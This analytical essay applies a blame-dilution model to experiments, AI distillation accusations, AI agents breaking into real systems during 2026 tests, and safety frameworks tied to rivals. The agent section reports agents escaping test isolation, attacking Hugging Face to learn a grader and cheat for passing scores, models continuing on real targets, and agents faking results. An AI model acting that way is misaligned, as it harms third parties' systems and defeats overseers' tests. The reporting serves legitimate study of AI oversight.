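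Public-goods players who are punished despite contributing also tend to contribute less afterward, a reaction that the cyberattack model leaves out. In the model, false accusations that A cannot avoid have no effect on whether A violates. In the experiment by Grechenig and colleagues, players who had contributed at least the average amount gave about half a unit less in the next round for each punishment point they received, while below-average contributors gave about 0.7 units more. Ambrus and Greiner likewise found that punished contributors became less likely to contribute again. The effect was weaker, but still present, if the player's record had been wrong.

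B's violations could therefore encourage A's in another way. They cause more false accusations against A, and A may stop complying out of resentment or because compliance no longer seems to protect it. As with blame dilution, an observer would see A violate more after B did, even if violating added as much to A's risk as before.

### Groups in which nobody feels decisive

People may also behave worse in a group because each thinks the harm will happen anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested this by offering people money to let mice be killed. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, but participants learned this only afterwards.

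Falk and Szech (2017) give the details in an earlier working paper with the same title. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% accepted €10 in exchange for the death of one mouse. Another 128 people decided simultaneously in groups of eight. Each could take €10, but if any member did, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups, 58.6% took the money, and every group lost all its mice.

At that rate, the chance that the other seven members of a group would all refuse was only about 0.2%. Participants' median guess was much higher, at about 10%, but those who thought their own decision was unlikely to matter were much more willing to take the money. Of the 17 who guessed that nobody else in their group had taken it, only one took it. Some people may have adjusted their guesses to excuse their choice, but in a second experiment, about donations to children with cancer, uninvolved observers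 made similar guesses to the participants.

In the donation experiment, 39.7% of people deciding alone kept €10 instead of giving €15 to the charity. In groups where one selfish choice destroyed the whole donation, 58.3% kept the money when all decided at once and 72.1% when they decided in turn. Once participants learned that somebody had already destroyed the donation, hardly any of them gave up their €10.

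Selfish choices thus spread from one participant to another because they became morally easier to make. There was no punisher, so a lower risk of punishment cannot explain the spread. In the mouse experiment, participants were paid in sealed envelopes, so neither the other participants nor the staff who handed them over knew what anyone had earned. About 18% of the group members who saw no chance of affecting the outcome still refused to have the mice killed, which suggests that they cared about what they did as well as about its consequences.

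This excuse is strongest when several people contribute to a harm that one of them could have caused alone. It is weaker when each violation does its own damage, as in the cyberattack model, where an attack by A harms the victim whether or not B attacks on another occasion. If the punisher can always identify the culprit, blame dilution disappears, but people can still believe that the harm would have happened anyway.

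### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments tests whether making one suspect more aggressive leads another to violate more because it is less suspect. A laboratory test could give A and B separate opportunities to take money from a third player, who sees an unreliable clue about the culprit and decides whom to punish. The experimenter would raise only B's gain from taking money and tell everyone. In a second version of the game, the clue would always be right. If raising B's gain made A take money more often only when the clue was unreliable, imitation and moral excuses would be poor explanations, because they should operate in both versions. The experimenter could also ask the third player how likely each suspect was to be guilty.

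Such a test would need many participants. In the earlier example with two attackers, A and B, and clues that are right 70% of the time, doubling B's benefits raised A's attack rate from 42% to 49%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 800 independent decisions by A in each condition. Under the same equations, replacing B with a computer program that always attacks would raise A's rate to about 55%, and the experimenter would need only about 230 decisions per condition.

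The most useful event for a field study would change B's activity for reasons unrelated to the other suspects, as the arrest of a prolific hacking group might. If B had been drawing blame away from others, attackers whose traces resemble B's should attack less once people know that B has stopped, while attackers with distinctive traces should attack about as often as before.

The researcher would also need to count attacks correctly, which is difficult because the usual records depend on the same uncertain attributions. Among the four suspects, A committed ten violations both before and after B tripled its own. A database that treated every clue as correct would show A's violations rising from ten to twelve, a false sign of contagion. A database that recorded a culprit only when suspicion exceeded two thirds would show them falling from ten to zero, as though B's violations had restrained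 A. Confessions or records from seized servers would be more reliable, provided that investigators had obtained them without relying on the suspects' reputations.

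## AI companies accused of secretly copying rivals' models

In 2026 American AI developers accused a growing number of Chinese companies of copying their models by distillation, training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the accusations concern secret, large-scale distillation of a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms of service. The accusers had an advantage over most victims of cyberattacks because most of the alleged copying took place through their own services, where they could examine the requests.

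### Who accused whom

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a US House committee a memo about DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had shaken markets a year earlier. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to The News, OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees and said that employees had written code to collect its models' answers for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

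Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its model Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed each campaign to one company "with high confidence", but gave no percentage. Its evidence included network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that saw the same activity. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans.

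In June, Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about Alibaba. Lawfare reports that the letter attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven companies, again with high confidence.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Rough daily average in the September count |
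|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no total given | – |
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | not named | 3.4 million in 17 days | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 in 20 days | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | not named | no total given | – |

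These figures measure traffic, which is only a loose guide to how much each company copied. Moonshot, for example, allegedly passed its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Most of the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over one ten-day period were used to clean up material Zhipu had already collected.

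In the same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as their targets. The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, which they thought was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing about the campaigns is a weaker charge than directing them.

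The advisory lists GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for later versions, but not for the original R1.

### Replies and outside evidence

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Moonshot could be right about why K3 improved and still have sent the requests, since the evidence about who used the accounts shows little about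 how much the answers helped.

Other replies defended distillation itself. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

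The accusers have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used its February findings to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Outsiders cannot inspect its records of who sent which requests. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people have also accused American developers of training models on other people's data without permission. Companies outside China also distill rivals' models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI cited the admission when it announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, a coding tool that Musk's SpaceX had bought.

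Some support for the accusations comes from outside the two companies. Just Security reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft researchers saw individuals allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, though Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, describes more independent evidence from a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. The review found that distillation of American models had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. These documents make the accusations more plausible in general, but they do not establish who ran the secret campaigns.

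### What happened to the accused

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the campaigns. It says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together. But Anthropic already refused to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the bans only removed access the companies were not supposed to have. New accounts soon replaced the old ones.

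In an April memo, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a cable, the State Department mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and, according to TechRadar, asked American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. In July American officials complained to Chinese regulators, who said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. By mid-October the American government had added no company to the list over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

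Other measures affect whole classes of customers. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes its answers less useful for training another model. Anthropic also restricts what new accounts can do with one of its models, and may require customers to prove their identity if it detects signs of abuse. These precautions can inconvenience honest customers. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that AI companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

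In November, the US Commerce Department took a far heavier measure, extending its chip controls to certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects to go at least twelve months between major releases, up from six, if it loses all its overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and American developers as clamping down on Chinese developers generally.

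The rule applies whether or not a company has distilled anyone's model, so it is not a punishment for distillation in the sense used in the cyberattack model. It also gives a Chinese developer no reason to stop distilling, because the developer faces the rule either way, just as it would face a group penalty that others had already triggered.

### Whether the number of suspects protected anyone

The public cases show little sign that blaming one company reduces the blame on others. Anthropic named more companies in September than in February without becoming less confident about any of them. Several companies can distil the same model at once, so proof that Alibaba did so does not clear DeepSeek. The investigation of Alibaba even helped to expose DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from those two companies.

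But Anthropic's report covers only campaigns that Anthropic could attribute. If uncertainty about the culprit protected some companies, the report would omit their campaigns. This uncertainty is most likely when a developer buys saved conversations from a third party, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, because the developer doesn't have to send the original requests itself. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct copying.

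The effect of another distiller on the others also depends on whether the punisher has to identify a company or only a suspicious account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 accounts show the same unusual pattern of use. Company A uses 60 of them to distil a model, and the other 40 belong to honest customers. Company B then opens 60 more accounts that look exactly the same.

| | Chance that a suspicious account is distilling | Chance that it belongs to A |
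|---|---|---|
| Before B starts | 60 of 100 = 60% | 60 of 100 = 60% |
| After B starts | 120 of 160 = 75% | 60 of 160 = 37.5% |

After B's violations, a government that wants to sanction the company behind an account has less reason to suspect A, which is blame dilution. But a provider that blocks any account more than two thirds likely to be distilling now has reason to block A's accounts, which it would have left alone before.

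The agencies' advice to providers relies on this easier kind of identification. They recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can move suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. Both measures make copying less valuable even if the provider never learns which company is responsible. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Because the customer bears much of the harm from such a mistake, a provider may act on weaker suspicion than it should.

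### Why the practice continued

Anthropic had publicly named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax months before all three appeared in its September report. If Anthropic is right about who was responsible, doubt about their guilt cannot explain why the three companies continued. They had reason to hide their accounts even if nobody else was a suspect, because a provider would close any accounts it recognised as theirs.

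The longer list of names in September does not prove that distillation had spread from those three to the others, because investigators may have discovered the campaigns at different times. The agencies date the campaigns by Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun to late 2025, before Anthropic published its first accusations. The much larger number of exchanges in September could reflect better detection as well as more copying.

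Some distillation was done openly, so no one needed other suspects to deflect blame. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a November 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model.

Weak penalties fit the record better than shared blame does. A company that loses only forbidden accounts, and can replace them, risks little by trying again, whatever other companies do. Under enforcement overload, one company's copying would make a provider less likely to catch another. Checking this would require knowing what share of each company's accounts the provider found, and how quickly, as the number of campaigns grew. Anthropic has not published those figures.

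The gains clearly mattered too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model after safeguards reduced the quality of what it collected. According to Anthropic, Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. If Anthropic is right about the motive, Zhipu was responding to how much it could obtain from each model.

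These choices show only that the companies expected to gain more than they risked, not whether a smaller gain or a heavier penalty would have stopped them sooner. They also do not establish competitive pressure, which requires that a company lose more by abstaining when its rivals copy than when they do not. A former Alibaba engineer quoted by The Standard said that a developer short of computing power can pay for one difficult answer and use it repeatedly, a motive that would exist without any rivals. Chip controls strengthened that motive for many Chinese developers at about the same time, so they could all have taken up distillation without influencing one another. Internal messages showing that a company started because a competitor had would be much better evidence of competitive pressure than the accounts and request totals published so far.

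## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents from several companies

In July 2026 OpenAI learned that it was responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. AI agents it was testing had carried out the attack, which nobody at the company had ordered. An AI agent is a model that can use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into real organisations' systems during tests. These cases differ from the cyberattack model, in which every attacker decides to attack and knows it has done so.

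### From the attack to OpenAI's admission

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company had switched off some of the agents' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

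On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model the agents ran on. It suggested that they used either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or a freely downloadable model that had no restrictions. Both possibilities fit a criminal or a hostile state better than a developer testing its own model. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* mentions days of speculation about an "external AI agent".

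The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. This activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but investigators looking into it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about replacing the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

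The victim, Hugging Face, and the developer, OpenAI, together attributed the attack nine days after it began and seven days after it ended. Before that, Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI but had not publicly connected the company with the attack. Bayes' rule can divide suspicion only among the explanations an investigator considers, so if an investigator assigns zero probability to a developer's own test having gone wrong, no evidence can raise that probability.

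Hugging Face also cleared some bystanders. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its statement that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in running OpenAI's test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports a correction that the agents had used an insecure application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, but had not hacked Modal itself.

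On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how OpenAI's scoring program worked, so that they could get a passing score by cheating.

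### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began its review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In six of the runs, versions of Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. Anthropic notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

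Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test. The article repeats The Next Web's earlier description of the summer's events as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor".

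In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found signs that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity in August.

| Incident | When it began | Who identified the developer | When |
|---|---|---|---|
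| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 20 July |
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face | 13 May | OpenAI in part, then an independent researcher | August and September |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | April (earliest) | Anthropic | 24 July |
| A Claude model enters outside systems | January | Anthropic | August |

Anthropic's incidents were mostly detection failures, as the cyberattack model uses the term. The victims Anthropic reached did not know there was anything to investigate, so no rival's reputation could have drawn suspicion away from it. Blame dilution could have had more effect in the Hugging Face case, but only during the four days between the public disclosure and the discovery of the culprit.

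Other agents had already misbehaved less conspicuously. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR report from May that drew on internal models and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by leaving test environments and others by faking results.

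### Whether later disclosures shifted the blame

Once OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, a break-in by another company's agent could make OpenAI look less careless, but not less likely to be the culprit. Suppose a regulator thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and expects 10% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones to cause a break-in in a given year. One break-in raises the probability that the developer was careless from 50% to 80%. If the regulator then learns of other companies' break-ins and raises its estimate for careful developers from 10% to 30%, that probability drops to 57%.

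The more specific evidence against OpenAI limits this effect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. It made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Anthropic's troubles do not justify these decisions.

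OpenAI supplied most of this evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period began slightly earlier, on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's handling of the investigation. The independent report therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did much more than its account of how carefully staff supervised them.

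Anthropic tried to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's. It praised OpenAI for publishing its findings, then listed the differences: Anthropic had found its own incidents by looking for them, its models had used an open connection, and its latest model had stopped when it recognised that the target was real. An older model, Opus 4.7, had carried on after recognising that a system was real.

Observers disagreed about what the two companies' disclosures implied for the rest of the industry. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* argues that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern, though they show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Willison (2026), writing on the day of Anthropic's disclosure, thought a pattern was forming. Either way, a developer whose agents break in somewhere after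 July can hardly claim that the break-in was unforeseeable, so the early disclosures may make later break-ins more blameworthy.

Scrutiny of OpenAI continued as other names came up, and The Straits Times described it as increasing in September. Outside researchers were then linking further incidents to the company's agents, including activity on a dormant German wiki and in RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them. Its July admission had given investigators something to compare new evidence with. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said the May probing matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Such comparisons make it easier to trace OpenAI's agents, but they could also protect a criminal whose agents leave similar traces, because investigators now have more reason to suspect OpenAI first.

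Other developers also came under scrutiny, but the timing of official action makes its cause hard to establish. Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that when Anthropic disclosed its incidents, the White House was already debating stricter regulation and had only days left to draw up a voluntary framework. On 30 September, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. But Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, neither OpenAI's admission nor Anthropic's caused the inquiry, although both may have changed what the investigators ask about.

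The pauses do not show outside punishment either, because each company was responding to what it had found in its own systems. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, a week before the public knew of its incidents, and OpenAI stopped training and running the main model involved on 25 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt in training at Anthropic.

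Anthropic states that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review, which is the clearest link between one company's admission and scrutiny of another. The admissions also led to proposals that would affect all developers. METR called on AI companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Next Web, OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. A company that has already disclosed an incident has an additional reason to want such a rule, because its rivals would have to disclose theirs too.

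### Choosing how much to spend on containment

The companies chose how much effort to put into preventing their agents from breaking in, though they did not choose the break-ins themselves. The cyberattack model can describe this choice if the benefit of a violation is the money and time a company saves by containing its agents less thoroughly. Each company's rate of break-ins replaces its attack rate, and the punisher still has to work out whose agents were responsible.

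Suppose that four developers each spend $1 million a year on containment, which reduces the chance that their agents break in somewhere that year from 40% to 10%. Punishment costs a developer $7 million. The evidence and the punisher are the same as in the example with four suspects, so a break-in leads to punishment 52% of the time. Containment then saves developer A

(40% − 10%) × 52% × $7 million,

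or about $1.09 million in expected punishment, slightly more than it costs. If B becomes so careless that its chance of a break-in triples, A's risk of punishment after a break-in of its own falls to 43%. Containment now saves A only about $0.90 million. A has reason to cut back, at least until its own extra break-ins draw enough suspicion to make the spending worthwhile again. Blame dilution can thus spread carelessness even if nobody wants a break-in.

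This version assumes that a company knows how much each dollar spent on containment reduces its risk. OpenAI had described its test environment as highly isolated, and Anthropic did not know that its partner's machines were online. A company that wrongly believes it is safe will not change its spending when the penalty rises or when a rival becomes a likelier suspect. This kind of carelessness has more to do with what a company fails to check than with who it expects to be blamed.

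A company may also have reasons to contain its agents besides avoiding punishment. OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to part of them. When a developer suffers more of the damage itself, its spending on containment depends less on whether outsiders can identify it as the source.

Another difficulty is that containment spending can change the evidence. Some of it buys monitoring, which makes a company more likely to discover its own break-ins. A developer that cuts its monitoring may therefore have more break-ins and also leave investigators with less evidence. In the basic cyberattack model, by contrast, the quality of the evidence does not depend on how often an attacker attacks.

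If several developers use the same testing company, one mistake there can cause break-ins by all their models at once, without any model influencing another. News of a break-in by one client's model then makes the other clients more suspect, which is the reverse of blame dilution. If one client pays for a thorough inspection of the testing company, another may need to spend less on its own inspection. Spending on such inspections can therefore be a strategic substitute even if blame dilution makes other containment spending a strategic complement.

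Finally, the model treats every attacker as either guilty or innocent, while carelessness is a matter of degree. A regulator could avoid judging carelessness by penalising a developer for every break-in by its agents, which would still give the developer a reason to spend on prevention. But this would also punish careful companies that were unlucky. To penalise only careless companies, the regulator would need records of what their staff knew and did, as well as evidence of whose agents were responsible.

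### Confessing after others have confessed

OpenAI had little choice about admitting its part in the attack, since Hugging Face had seen the same matching records by the time OpenAI recognised its own role. Anthropic had more choice about going public, because the victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins. But after it notified them and Irregular, it could no longer count on secrecy either.

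Suppose a company has found a break-in by its own agents that nobody else has linked to it. Let d be the cost of disclosing it, C the larger cost if someone else exposes it, and q the chance of exposure. Disclosure is worthwhile if

d < q × C.

Suppose disclosing a break-in would do a company 2 units of harm (d), and being exposed would do it 10. The company should disclose if the chance of exposure (q) is above 20%. Earlier confessions by other companies can raise q, because victims and researchers learn what to look for. They can also reduce d, because the company is no longer the only one with an embarrassing story. If d falls to 1, the company should disclose if q is above 10%. Confessions are then strategic complements, meaning that each company's confession gives the others more reason to confess.

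They may have the opposite effect if the first company to confess suffers badly for it. Wijk and colleagues say they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Hugging Face gave others little reason to fear confessing to a victim. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes its chief executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". When the article appeared, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

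A company can disclose only the break-ins it finds, and it may prefer not to look. Suppose it loses only 6 from exposure if it can truthfully say that it did not know. It then loses 6q on average from a break-in it leaves undiscovered, where q is the chance of exposure, and 2 from one it finds and discloses. Looking is worthwhile only if q is above one third, even ignoring the effort of searching. So when q is between 20% and 33%, a company that knew about a break-in would disclose it, but one that did not know would rather stay ignorant.

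OpenAI's admission seems to have mattered most at this earlier stage. It prompted Anthropic's first search, which took only a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. In the much larger search for the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and selected 9.2 million for closer examination, which in The Next Web's view almost no other developer could do. The Next Web also points out that companies have to report such incidents only once they know about them. A law that required disclosure but not a search would therefore leave companies with the same reason not to look, unless it punished avoidable ignorance as heavily as concealment.

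## Public safety promises and the pull of competitors

When an AI developer publicly drops a safety promise, competitive pressure can explain why others might follow, because a developer that delays a model to finish its safety tests may lose customers to a rival that skips them. Blame dilution cannot explain it, because everyone already knows which developer dropped the promise.

Most of these promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, voluntary documents in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and which safeguards they will add if they find any. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its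 models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with ones that depend partly on what its competitors do.

### A promise that costs more when rivals break theirs

Suppose several companies have promised not to release a model before finishing certain tests, and everyone can see who breaks the promise. Let g be what a company gains by breaking it and f the penalty that always follows, whether a fine or lost trust. Each rival that breaks the promise costs the company d if the company keeps its own promise, and e if it doesn't. When k rivals break theirs, the company's gain from breaking its own is

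g − f + k × (d − e).

If d is larger than e, this gain grows with every rival that breaks the promise. Violations are then strategic complements, even though the punisher never blames the wrong company and the penalty never changes. In practice, f may also fall if customers and officials excuse a broken promise more readily once others have broken theirs. That would strengthen the effect, but the effect occurs even if f stays constant.

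In an invented example with two companies, each earns $100 million if both keep the promise. Breaking it gains a company 20 and always costs it a penalty of 30. A rival's violation costs a company 40 if it keeps the promise and 15 if it breaks it too. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | 100, 100 | 60, 90 |
| A breaks its promise | 90, 60 | 75, 75 |

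Company A loses 10 by breaking the promise if company B keeps it, but gains 15 by breaking it if B does too. Both keeping the promise is therefore stable, and so is both breaking it, though each company is 25 worse off when both break it than when both keep it. A penalty above 45 would make A keep the promise whatever B did, and a penalty below 20 would make A break it whatever B did. Between 20 and 45, both outcomes are possible.

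A may also have to decide before it knows what B will do. In that case, it should keep its promise only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to do the same. A could therefore abandon its promise because it expects B to break one, even though B has done nothing wrong.

A competitor's violation does not always make a company more willing to break its own promise. Suppose only the first rushed release wins customers. If B has already rushed, A loses 40 whatever it does and gains nothing by rushing too, so it earns 60 by keeping the promise and 30 by breaking it. B's violation hurts A as much as before but makes A more willing to comply. Violations are complements only if breaking the promise wins back some of what the rival took.

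### How three developers tie their promises to their rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But in a footnote, Anthropic reserved the option to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures. The third version, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", already in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), links the two. The details below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

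OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In mid-2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

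In the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google writes that its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", but the framework contains no permission to relax any of them.

| Developer | What rivals do | What follows for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | It must show that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while its lead lasts |
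| Anthropic | Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can show that the risk is contained | It must match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| OpenAI | One rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may relax its requirements, under the four conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Some rivals offer less protection | Its own measures do less good, but it states no change in its duties |

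Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean, roughly, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or one that is helping to double the pace of AI progress. Its commitments to delay cover cases where it is well ahead or where every close rival is careful, but not a close race in which one rival is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

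Anthropic's commitment to match its rivals applies only if every one of them meets the standard, so the least careful rival can release Anthropic from it. If Anthropic has four close rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four do is only 66%. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

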